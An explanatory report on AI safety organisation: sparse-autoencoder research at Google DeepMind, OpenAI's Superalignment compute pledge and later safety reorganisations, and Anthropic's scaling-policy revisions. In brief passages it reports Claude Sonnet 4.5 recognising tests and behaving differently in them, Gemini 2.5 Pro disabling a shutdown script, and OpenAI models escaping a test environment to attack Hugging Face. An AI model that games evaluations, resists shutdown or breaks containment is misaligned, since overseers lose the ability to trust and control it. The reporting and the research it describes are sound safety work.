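The SAEs did help in one way, by exposing accidental clues in the data. One direction that separated harmful from harmless prompts very well was responding to question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed these clues before the main comparison. This also helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have relied on the same clues, so the final scores somewhat understate what the SAEs contributed. Smith and colleagues thought they could have found the clues by simpler means, given more time.

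### Why the team changed direction

Smith and colleagues wrote that their failed test was not enough on its own to justify abandoning SAEs. But other groups had also found SAEs disappointing for removing knowledge from a model and for steering its behaviour. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, had found that linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than SAE probes. SAEs had succeeded mostly on narrow tasks. The team argued that if SAEs were a great advance, it shouldn't be so hard to find a task on which they outperformed other methods.

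*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) was the broadest of these studies and ran in parallel with the team's own work. It covered 113 datasets, with tasks as different as checking grammar and guessing whether a headline came from a newspaper's front page. For each dataset, the researchers used validation data to pick the best of five ordinary methods, then added SAE probes to the options and measured whether the final result improved. They repeated this under four conditions that might favour SAEs: very few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data from a different source. SAE probes gave no consistent advantage in any of them.

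Several early successes for sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes disappeared when the researchers compared them with stronger ordinary probes. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that combining information from all the words in a text raised the share of cases that SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes were still using only the last word, and when the researchers gave them the whole text too, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%. The two lead authors wrote that they had wanted SAEs to win and had repeatedly been misled by promising first results.

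This evidence is less independent than it looks, because Nanda and Rajamanoharan also co-wrote Kantamneni and colleagues' paper, and its lead authors did the work in a training programme under Nanda. Even so, the range of datasets makes it much harder to blame the team's result on one unlucky choice of task.

The team announced it was deprioritising basic SAE research "for the moment" and thought the field had probably invested too much in it. It would keep SAEs as a tool, especially for investigating puzzling behaviour. Its researchers would move on to comparing versions of a model, studying models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length before answering.

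### A limit of the method or of the task

When the results appeared, Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment didn't test what the team said it did. Marks thought that even a perfect SAE, one that split a model's activations into clear concepts and left nothing out, might not produce probes that worked better on unfamiliar data. The experiment tested whether a classifier works better when it relies on a few understandable concepts. If it doesn't, interpretability is of limited use for this kind of task, and a better SAE wouldn't help.

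Smith and colleagues had partly anticipated this. "Harmful intent" might combine many concepts, in which case even an ideal SAE would need a long list of directions to describe it. Or the concept might be simple and their SAEs might have failed to learn it, a problem that better training could fix. They suspected that both causes played a part but couldn't separate them.

Nanda replied that he had changed his mind because of all the failures together, including known defects such as missing concepts. He added that if researchers justify SAEs by their usefulness, then scoring far below a linear probe on a useful task counts against them, whatever the cause. He would have been content with a score slightly below the probe's. His colleagues disagreed about how much weight this experiment deserved.

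Both positions can be right because they address different questions. Nanda's reply settles that a developer who wants to detect harmful prompts should use the linear probe, but the experiment is much weaker evidence about whether SAEs can ever reveal a model's concepts. Marks also pointed out that some of the evidence should have lowered the team's opinion of interpretability generally. Arthur Conmy, one of the team's researchers, replied that his opinion had fallen and that he had mostly moved to other kinds of work.

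A commenter on the post also pointed out that the labels in the experiment reflected people's idea of harmful intent, which might differ slightly from the model's own concept. An SAE that had captured the model's concept perfectly would then still disagree with some of the labels. A fairer test might measure how well the SAE predicts the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request. The team's test couldn't rule out this mismatch between the two concepts, although a developer that wants to catch harmful prompts needs the human definition.

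Marks was also disappointed by the tasks that researchers had been choosing. He thought most of interpretability's value lay in cases where nobody can collect data that isolates the problem. For example, an AI model whose users agree with its answers may be reporting what it believes or what it expects them to believe, and examples where the two match can't show which. Linear probes are hard to beat when there are thousands of labelled prompts, but here there is no suitable data to train one on. One respondent questioned whether such cases would arise often in practice, since researchers could put the effort they spend on interpretability into collecting better data.

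### Evidence from artificial data

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) took a different approach in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. There was no known list of concepts to check SAEs against, so they created 3,200 random directions to serve as one. They mixed about 20 at a time into artificial activations and checked whether four types of SAE could recover the original directions.

In the more realistic version, where some directions were much more common than others, each of the four types of SAE accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, mainly the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, and 99.9% in a simpler version where all directions were equally common. The failure therefore wasn't uniform, but the result shows that an SAE can rebuild activations fairly well while missing most of what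 produced them. This casts doubt on the measure that Google DeepMind's team had relied on in 2024.

Korznikov and colleagues then used real models to compare ordinary SAEs with versions whose directions had to stay close to random starting points. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for how interpretable their directions were, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and 0.73 for making targeted changes to the model's output, against 0.72.

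These restricted SAEs are less random than they sound. Each direction had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. That still allows a similarity of up to 0.6 to any unrelated direction the SAE needs to learn. In one of the models tested, whose activations are lists of 2,304 numbers, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so the restricted SAEs had plenty of room to learn something real. When the researchers froze the directions completely, the score for targeted changes fell to around 0.6. But on a test of whether a single direction could identify a concept, completely random directions sometimes did as well as trained ones, probably because a dictionary of that size contains some directions that fit a concept by chance.

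The researchers call their findings a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". That is a fair reading, because the study doesn't test whether SAEs are useful for safety. It mainly supports the Google DeepMind team's view that the team had been measuring the wrong thing. The study played no part in the team's decision to change direction, since it appeared afterwards.

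### Where SAEs and other methods worked

SAEs have done better at finding things that researchers weren't looking for. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the Google DeepMind team's December 2025 account of its new approach, gives an example from a project on false answers. Researchers came across directions that seemed to represent whether the model could recall any facts about a person or thing. Strengthening or weakening these directions could make the model invent an answer instead of saying it didn't know, or the reverse.

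SAEs also helped researchers find a goal that others had hidden in a model. Marks, who had worked on the exercise, acknowledged that this success looked less impressive once an ordinary search of the training data proved a good alternative.

SAE probes have usually done worse than ordinary probes at detection, but there are exceptions here too. Researchers at Anthropic found that SAE probes had a slight advantage in spotting misuse of biology, and another group found them better at recognising personal information, though not when all the data was in English. A developer might reasonably try an SAE for such a task, but would want to compare it with a good ordinary probe first.

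Anthropic has continued to invest in interpretability and to use it in testing its models. Its best-known result from 2025 concerned Claude Sonnet 4.5, which appeared to show no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests. The model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well in them. A small team led by Jack Lindsey compared the model's activations on two prompts, one suggesting a test and one suggesting real use, and subtracted the difference from its activations as it ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%.

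This result bears on the dispute with Marks because Anthropic lacked convincing test data. Working on the model's activations helped where collecting more examples was difficult, but SAEs did no better than a single subtraction. Google DeepMind considers the result a triumph for people with interpretability skills but not for interpretability itself, since the method required little understanding of the model. Subtracting the difference might have made the model behave worse for some other reason, though Google DeepMind doubts this.

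Anthropic has also used cross-layer transcoders, which are related to SAEs, to trace how a model arrives at an answer, and found that a model can plan ahead without writing the plan down. Goodfire, an interpretability company, began designing SAEs to steer models well, accepting some loss of accuracy in how they reconstruct the models' activations.

### The change of direction since 2025

The decision about sparse autoencoders (SAEs) grew into a change in the team's whole approach. In December 2025, Google DeepMind said the team had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer models and would work on problems whose solution might directly make advanced AI safer. The team would start with the simplest method that might work, such as reading a model's written reasoning, and build something more complicated only if that failed.

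The team also aims to find out within two weeks whether an exploratory idea is promising. Researchers who want to continue without a practical task to test it on should set a second time limit and not extend it. The team allows longer for inherently slow work, but thinks researchers more often persist too long than give up too soon.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, sometimes disabled a script that was supposed to shut it down. The team investigating this read the model's reasoning and found confusion in it about which instruction took priority. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown did, the model always complied. The team stopped there, without examining the model's internals.

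The same month, the team released Gemma Scope 2, a much larger set of SAEs and related tools than its 2024 collection. It covers models of up to 27 billion parameters, and the team stored about 110 petabytes of data to produce it. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* said that basic research on such tools was still a low priority. The team was providing tools for others rather than returning to its old research programme. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) gave a surge of outside research with SAEs as the reason for the release. For the release, the team also used a method of suppressing overactive directions similar to one it had described alongside its negative results.

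### What allowed the team to stop

The practical task mattered most, because it was a test the SAEs could fail. The linear probe mattered almost as much, because without it the experiment could easily have looked like a success. A handful of SAE directions identified familiar harmful prompts almost perfectly, and extra training on chat data improved the results on unfamiliar ones. A team that compared its new SAEs only with its old ones could have reported steady progress for another year.

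The team had already decided to stop before it published the results. By announcing the decision in a post, it showed its reasoning to people who disagreed and gave other groups a chance to avoid the same mistakes. The team would also find it awkward to return quietly to the old programme after the post.

The Google DeepMind researchers could use their experience of working inside models on other safety problems, so ending the research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) didn't mean ending anyone's career. Google DeepMind said that the team had a lot of freedom to choose its work and was not trying to prove itself useful to Google. No product launch seems to have depended on the SAEs. These conditions are much more favourable for ending research than those facing a manager who has promised a product to the rest of the company.

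The team did this without a new decision maker, the remedy that worked best in experiments on failing products. Seven of the eight people who reported the negative results had also co-written the original Gemma Scope paper, so they had as much reason as anyone to explain the results away. The team also didn't publish a rule beforehand about what result would make them stop. A strong habit of comparing methods fairly may have partly served the same purpose, but developers would be unwise to count on every team having that habit.

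### What a wrong stop would look like

A team can run a careful experiment and still stop the wrong project. The most likely mistake is the one Marks described, which is to judge a method on a task where a simpler method was always going to do better. Suppose the hypothetical lie-detector team compares an SAE with a linear probe on 5,000 labelled lies and drops the SAE because the probe performs better. Two years later, a model deceives people in a way that nobody has labelled, and the probe misses it. The original experiment was correct, but it measured performance on known kinds of lies, when the SAE's main purpose was to find unknown ones.

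A team could guard against this by testing both abilities before stopping. It could hide an unfamiliar kind of deception in a model and see whether colleagues who don't know what was hidden find it faster with an SAE than without one. If the method failed that test as well, dropping it would be much safer.

Another mistake is to stop while the defects are still fixable. Smith and colleagues admitted that it was extremely hard to tell a fundamental problem from one that a better design would solve, and pointed to a recent type of sparse autoencoder (SAE) that had made substantial progress on two known faults. Short time limits make this mistake more likely. Lindsey's team supervised a project on what makes a model act like an assistant, in which the researchers worked for a month or two without a clear goal before finding something that might make models harder to jailbreak. Google DeepMind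 thinks the project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had insisted on a practical task from the start, but also that this team had advantages most others lack, including early access to new models.

Critics worry about how such tests affect a whole field. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if interpretability methods must always compete with methods that take fewer resources and ignore a model's internals, research will be kept for beating those methods rather than for producing understanding. A commenter on Google DeepMind's essay doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be useful for. The DeepMind team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though its members disagree about how many. The team thinks too many already do, but this is hard to verify, and it says it is unsure how crowded ambitious reverse-engineering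 is.

Wrongly abandoning a method does less harm if other developers are still working on it. Suppose three developers each have a 20% chance of wrongly abandoning a promising idea. The chance that all three abandon it is 0.8% if they decide independently, but 20% if the other two follow the first. Real developers fall in between, because their researchers read the same papers and often change employers. Google DeepMind's team is influential and openly urged others to follow its new approach, so Anthropic's continued work on tools closely related to SAEs is important.

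Smith and colleagues also said they might return to SAE research if they found an important and tractable direction, or if someone made significant progress on its main problems. Gemma Scope 2 would save them, or anyone else, much of the work of starting again. But neither condition has a test, a date or a person responsible for checking it, so the team would return after a breakthrough elsewhere only if one of its members noticed and was willing to reopen the question.

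## How computing power and reorganisations end safety work without a formal decision

Google DeepMind's interpretability team chose to stop a line of research and published its reasons. Safety work can also end through a series of smaller decisions, without anyone deciding that it should.

Suppose the hypothetical lie-detector team asks for more chips in March, and managers refuse because a large training run needs them. The team's leader resigns in May. In June, two of the other four researchers move to an understaffed product team, and in August managers divide the remaining tasks between a monitoring team and a testing team. Each decision has a sensible reason, and a different manager may have made each one. By September, work on the lie detector has stopped without anyone deciding to cancel it. The developer is unlikely to reconsider, because there is no recorded decision to review and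 no one who has to defend it.

### The Superalignment team

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work on controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than people. Developers train today's models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and OpenAI expected this to fail once a model's work became too difficult for people to judge. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as good as a human one, and run it on vast amounts of computing power. The team would use AI systems to help check other AI systems, search automatically for dangerous behaviour, and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its methods detected them, and it could do very little of this without chips.

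OpenAI said in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligent AI. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder, led the new Superalignment team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported that most of the previous alignment team had joined the new one, and quoted Leike as saying that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

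The team lasted ten months. Kahn (2024) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received anything close to the promised share. Half a dozen people who knew the team's work said that OpenAI reassessed its computing budget every quarter, and that the team's allocation was always far below 20%. Researchers could request extra capacity, called "flex" compute, between budget meetings, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. According to these people, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Fortune.

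The team still produced some research, including experiments published in December 2023 in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one. But one source told Kahn that the shortage of computing power had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

In November 2023, Sutskever voted with other board members to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. Altman soon returned, and Sutskever left the board. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever never came back to work or directed the team again, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments about chips. Five sources said the problems got worse after this, while another said the team had been short of computing power from the start. Both could be true, but if the shortage began that early, OpenAI was already neglecting the pledge while Sutskever was its chief scientist and a board member, so his loss of influence can't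 be the whole explanation.

OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned two days later. The company then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) also quotes him as saying that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities.

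Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and said that the company had to keep improving its safety work to match each new model. According to Kahn, the approach they set out put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories about making future ones safe. A company may reasonably change its research priorities, but OpenAI had called the team its "chief basic research bet" less than a year earlier, and Altman and Brockman did not present the change as a response to failed experiments.

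Most of this account comes from anonymous sources, some of whom had probably lost an argument about resources. They also had good reasons to keep quiet, because OpenAI's exit agreements at the time threatened former employees with losing their vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman said OpenAI had never enforced the clause and would fix it. Leike made the central complaint under his own name. A later New Yorker investigation, as summarised by Tech Brew, put the team's share of computing power at about 1–2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. The two reports may share some sources, but neither figure is close to 20%.

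The best defence of OpenAI is that a small early allocation was sensible planning, because 25 people may not be able to make good use of a fifth of a large company's chips in their first few months. The refused requests count against this, because the team had plans for the capacity it requested.

### Four readings of 20%

One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never explained how it would calculate the 20%. The team didn't know whether to expect 20% every year for four years, 5% every year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

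An illustration shows how far apart these readings are. Suppose OpenAI starts with 100 units of computing capacity a year and trebles its capacity annually. The table shows how many units safety would get, with its share of that year's capacity in brackets:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's whole capacity | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 | 4,000 |
| 20% of each year's capacity | 20 (20%) | 60 (20%) | 180 (20%) | 540 (20%) | 800 |
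| 20% of the starting capacity, every year | 20 (20%) | 20 (6.7%) | 20 (2.2%) | 20 (0.7%) | 80 |
| 20% of the starting capacity, spread over four years | 5 (5%) | 5 (1.7%) | 5 (0.6%) | 5 (0.2%) | 20 |
| The same 20 units, mostly in the fourth year | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.3%) | 1 (0.1%) | 17 (0.6%) | 20 |

Safety work gets 40 times as much computing power under the most generous reading as under the least generous. The team that gets 20 units every year never has its allocation cut, but by the fourth year it has less than 1% of the company's capacity.

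If "secured to date" means only the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, the 800-unit reading is wrong. But it is understandable that people expected more. The announcement's subheading states only that OpenAI is "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", with no four-year period for the computing power. The South China Morning Post attached the four years to the word "secured", which suggests a fifth of all the computing power OpenAI had arranged to have over that period. "Secured" might also include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

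On the last reading in the table, OpenAI could have given the team 1% in its first year without breaking the pledge, and nobody could prove a breach until July 2027. This defence may be technically correct, but it is a poor one, because a team that receives almost nothing for three years can't do the early experiments it needs to learn how to use a large allocation in the fourth.

The announcement was also vague about who would get the computing power. In the main text of *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI dedicated it to the problem of aligning superintelligence and said it expected many teams to contribute. OpenAI could therefore refuse chips to the Superalignment team without breaking the commitment as worded, if other teams were using enough chips on the same problem.

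### How OpenAI restated the pledge

In July 2024, five US senators wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). If so, they asked what steps it was taking. They asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied to the lawmakers nine days later that the company would keep its promise to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). OpenAI also claimed in the letter that it had always meant the commitment to apply across the company and not to one team. Altman then wrote in a post reproduced by NDTV that at least a fifth of "the computing resources" would go to "safety efforts across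 the entire company".

This purpose is much broader than the original one. In 2023, OpenAI said that the Superalignment team's work was in addition to its existing efforts to make ChatGPT safer and prevent misuse. "Safety efforts across the entire company" would seem to include those existing efforts. If so, OpenAI could count the chips that run a misuse filter towards the 20% it had announced for research on superintelligence, and could reach that total without any new research.

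Altman's post also left out "secured to date". Taken literally, it was a promise of a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power, the most generous row in the table. He probably didn't intend that, since he presented the post as repeating what the company had said the previous July. The senators had left the same words out of their question, so they had little basis for objecting to his answer.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have published its own figure for the share of computing power that safety received. In a spring 2026 trial, Elon Musk, another co-founder, accused Altman of betraying a promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. The trial was unlikely to produce a detailed account of who got which chips because, as ABC News reported, the judge had warned lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by the dangers of AI. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he planned to appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury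 verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict doesn't settle whether OpenAI kept the pledge.

### What a checkable pledge would specify

To let outsiders check such a pledge, a developer would have to say what total the percentage refers to. It could count the chips running on a particular date, include those on order, or recalculate the total every quarter. It would also need to set a minimum for each quarter, so that managers couldn't withhold nearly all of the computing power until the final year.

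The pledge should be measured in computing power, not just the number of chips. If a safety team has 2% of a company's chips, but they run at a third of the speed of the others, the team has only about 0.7% of the company's computing power. If the New Yorker's report about old hardware is right, Superalignment had this problem.

Deciding what counts as safety is harder. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests makes it safer, but also helps make it a product that businesses will buy. A developer that counted all such training as safety could probably reach almost any percentage it liked. It would have less freedom to do this if it named the eligible projects before the quarter began and let an outsider check the list against the records.

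A company could pledge that in every quarter of 2027, at least 5% of the computing it uses for research and training will go to a specified list of projects, and that an outside auditor will publish the share within 60 days. OpenAI announced a larger share, 20%, but a team could point to a breach of this pledge within months. Publishing a percentage also wouldn't reveal how many chips the company owns.

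If the share of computing power is fixed, managers might fund weak safety projects just to reach the number. To avoid this, they could let a team return computing power it can't use, as long as the records distinguish what the team gave back from what managers refused. Under OpenAI's pledge, a low total could mean that the team lacked good ideas or that it had plenty but couldn't get the chips. Only the accounts of people who were there suggest that the team couldn't get the chips.

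### OpenAI's later reorganisations

OpenAI kept losing safety staff after it disbanded Superalignment. Fortune (2024) reported in August that roughly half of the employees working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most valuable work as well as people can, had left within a few months. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its record of "providing the most capable and safest AI systems". Departures on this scale can stop projects even if no team is formally closed.

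Two months later, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness, resigned, and the company split up his team. The team had studied how prepared OpenAI and the rest of the world were for AGI. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for it, and he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would disagree. He said he was leaving mainly because he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish.

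Brundage also told colleagues where the work would go. The economic research group moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, the other members joined various teams, and he was helping to transfer some projects to a Mission Alignment team that Joshua Achiam was building. This ending was much more orderly than Superalignment's because someone had considered which projects needed new owners.

The arrangement lasted about 16 months. In February 2026, OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment and reassigned its six or seven members, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*. Achiam became the company's chief futurist, and a spokesperson couldn't say where the others had gone. By August Achiam had left OpenAI too, according to a Financial Times report cited in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The projects Brundage handed over had by then lost two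 teams and two leaders in less than two years. Some may be continuing under other names, but it would be hard for an outsider to know whom to ask about them.

Closing a team as small as Mission Alignment may have done little harm. Part of its job was to develop ways of making AI reliably follow people's intentions in dangerous or hostile situations, and OpenAI had other researchers working on alignment. Merging two groups that do similar work can give both more computing power and more colleagues to check their results. But OpenAI should be able to disclose which work it merged and where, if it knows.

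OpenAI reorganised on a larger scale in July 2026. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese in the new position of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain replaced him as interim head. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), which relied on reporting by Wired, this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

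The new structure could help safety researchers get chips, because they now have the same boss as the researchers they compete with. It could also hide decisions to deny them chips. A dispute over computing power between two departments may reach the chief executive, who then has to choose, but a vice president who runs both can settle it in a quarterly budget without anyone above her learning of it.

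### The disputed end of the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether its models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. This was weeks after OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, repeated the report and then added OpenAI's response. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said. OpenAI said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself, all reporting to Jain, its head of safety. The company gave ETV Bharat the same statement. Constantin acknowledged that The Next Web should have asked for comment before publishing, but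 noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its story.

OpenAI's denial doesn't contradict the Financial Times's report that the company had given responsibility for biological and cyber risks to senior staff in existing teams. The dispute is largely about what counts as a team. OpenAI can say the team still exists because its leaders share a boss and a purpose, while the Financial Times can say it's gone because its members no longer belong to one unit.

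Constantin's article makes the more useful point that no single team now looks at all the risks together. Dividing the work by subject makes sense for tests that need specialists, since an expert on viruses may know nothing about hacking, but it works less well for dangers that cross subjects. A model slightly below the level of concern for both cyberattacks and improving itself might still be alarming, because it could break into a data centre and use the chips there to train a better version of itself. Two specialists could each correctly report that the model hadn't reached their threshold. Jain is the obvious person to combine their findings, but OpenAI's statement doesn't make clear whether she has staff assigned to do this.

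OpenAI reduced its safety staff when it fired three safety researchers in the autumn, but the firings are not evidence either way about what happened to Preparedness in July.

### xAI and the claim that everyone is responsible

Former employees of xAI, Musk's AI company, have claimed that it barely had a working safety team. Musk replied that safety is everyone's job.

A company can make safety everyone's job to some extent. Any engineer can report a worrying result or refuse to skip a test, and a company where people do this is probably safer than one where they leave it to a small department. But Musk's reply doesn't address the claim, because it could describe xAI whether each engineer spends half a day a week on safety or they all assume somebody else is doing it.

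Some safety work also needs specific people to be responsible for it. In Seoul, xAI and other companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which usually require tests for dangerous abilities. Somebody has to design those tests, reserve chips to run them and find experts to check the answers. A company without a safety department can assign these tasks to particular engineers, but it then needs to make sure they have time.

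Outsiders have little evidence to judge whether Musk or his former employees are right. Given xAI's poor grade for sharing information, the company may be doing either more or less safety work than its publications suggest.

### Separate and distributed safety teams

There is a serious argument for moving safety researchers into other teams. In 2024, OpenAI said it had folded the Superalignment researchers into its wider research staff instead of keeping them "cloistered". Holmes then considered the argument in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, an article for The Information, but also thought that critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority.

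Researchers who work alongside the people training a model can see its problems early, while they are still easy to fix. They also learn which safety methods would make the model too slow or too expensive to sell, and can look for better ones before anyone has worked for a year on the wrong design. A separate team may invent a method that works well in its own experiments but that no product team will adopt. Everyone else may also use the team's existence as an excuse to ignore safety. And as Superalignment found, a separate team can still face budget cuts if other managers control its chips.

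The argument is weaker for research that won't help any current product. Suppose the five lie-detector researchers join five different product teams, and each keeps one day a week for the old project. Their combined time still equals one full-time researcher, but each has to ask a manager who is working towards a launch for that day, and they may rarely all be free at once. If a launch takes up a researcher's free day for two months, the project loses that time even though the manager never decided to cancel it and may not know it exists.

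Testing a model before release is a different problem, because testers need to be willing to report bad news. In the experiments on escalation of commitment, the best remedy for clinging to a failing product was to bring in a new decision maker. A tester who has spent a year helping to build a model is not new to it, but may know more about where to look for faults. It is therefore probably best for the product team to help design the tests and for somebody outside the team to judge the results.

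A developer can organise different kinds of safety work differently. Misuse filters must run inside a product, so it makes sense for the people who build them to work with the product team. Research on models that don't exist yet needs a group with its own staff and a computing budget that managers can't cut every quarter. OpenAI seemed to want such a mixture in 2023, when it set up a central team and expected others to apply its methods. The plan failed at least partly because the central team couldn't get enough chips.

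Another advantage of separate teams is that outsiders can notice when they disappear. Journalists could report the closure of Superalignment because it had a name, two well-known leaders and a public promise. If OpenAI had spread the same 25 people across the company from the start, it could have moved half of them to other work without press coverage. This makes companies with named safety teams look worse than companies that never had a team to close.

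### How to tell whether the work survived

OpenAI still does safety research, but this doesn't show what happened to the experiments that Superalignment was running or wanted to run when it closed, because a company could lose a valuable project even while increasing its safety work overall.

The following evidence would help to settle such questions:

| Evidence | The work probably survived | The work probably ended |
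|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | A named person is in charge of each old project | The company names only a department |
| Staff time | Six months later, about as many hours go into the work as before | Former members mostly have other duties |
| Computing power | The work still gets chips, and managers still grant requests for more | Managers refuse requests, or nobody makes any |
| Tests | Each new model goes through the same tests or better ones | Tests vanish from reports and nothing replaces them |
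| Goals | Old goals have new dates, or a written reason for dropping them | Nobody has updated the goals since the reorganisation |

The number of refused requests for computing power can be misleading, because a team that has had ten requests refused may stop asking. Managers could then truthfully report that they had refused nothing that quarter. The size of the team's last few requests would be more informative than the number of recent refusals.

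Papers published in the first year after a team closes are also weak evidence of whether its work has continued. A paper that appears three months after the closure may describe earlier experiments, and a surviving project may need more than three months to produce anything new. Results from the second year are more informative, especially if they build on methods that the old team had only started to develop.

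Most of this evidence is internal, but a developer could collect it with little effort. When managers reorganise a team, they could list its unfinished projects and write down whether each one will continue, who will run it and how much computing power it will have. If someone outside the new teams checked the list six months later, any project that had stopped without a formal decision would at least get one.

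## How developers change or withdraw commitments

A developer usually has to rewrite a document to withdraw a published promise, whereas safety research can end without anyone deciding to end it. Outsiders can compare the old text with the new one, but they need to read closely because changing a few words can weaken a promise more than deleting a page elsewhere.

### The parts of a conditional commitment

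Most promises in frontier safety frameworks are conditional, and a complete one has four parts. The trigger is the event that brings the promise into force, usually a model gaining some dangerous ability. The required safeguard is what the developer must then have in place, and the consequence is what it must do if the safeguard is missing. The amendment procedure determines who can change any of this, and how. An invented promise shows how each part can become weaker or stronger:

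| Part | Invented promise | Weaker version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus | Managers conclude that the model poses a severe risk | The developer can't rule out that the model could guide a novice |
| Required safeguard | A filter that ten experts can't defeat in a week | An "appropriate" filter | The same filter, plus security against theft of the model |
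| Consequence | No release | Release with a published explanation | No release and no further training |
| Amendment | Board approval and 90 days' public notice | The chief executive can change it at any time | An outside body must also agree |

A developer can defeat this promise by weakening any one part of it. For example, a strict standard for the filter offers little protection if the chief executive can rewrite the promise just before a launch.

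Strengthening one part of a commitment is less reliable because the parts affect each other. A harsher consequence gives staff a stronger reason to decide that a model hasn't reached the trigger. If nobody knows how to build a required safeguard, the promise becomes a ban, and the company may prefer to change the promise. Anthropic and its staff gave versions of both arguments for rewriting the company's policy in 2026.

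### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. When a model reached a new capability threshold, the company had to meet the standards of the next level or pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described this as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels".

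Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic's promise always had an exception for competitors. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, had a much broader exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to make a serious case to the US government for regulation.

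The broader exception mattered a great deal because extreme emergencies are rare, whereas in a close race there may nearly always be a less careful competitor about to catch up. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers thought the pause was binding. Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

Anthropic had also weakened other parts of the policy before 2026, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). In March 2025, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, it narrowed that level's security standard to exclude protection against sophisticated insiders or any insider working for a foreign state. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only insiders who were both.

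Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people getting past the model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. The argument is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing if the company had made it well before it had to meet the standard.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. In it, the company separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do:

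| Subject | Earlier commitment | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping novices make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 protections | Keep protections at least this strong | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more dangerous |
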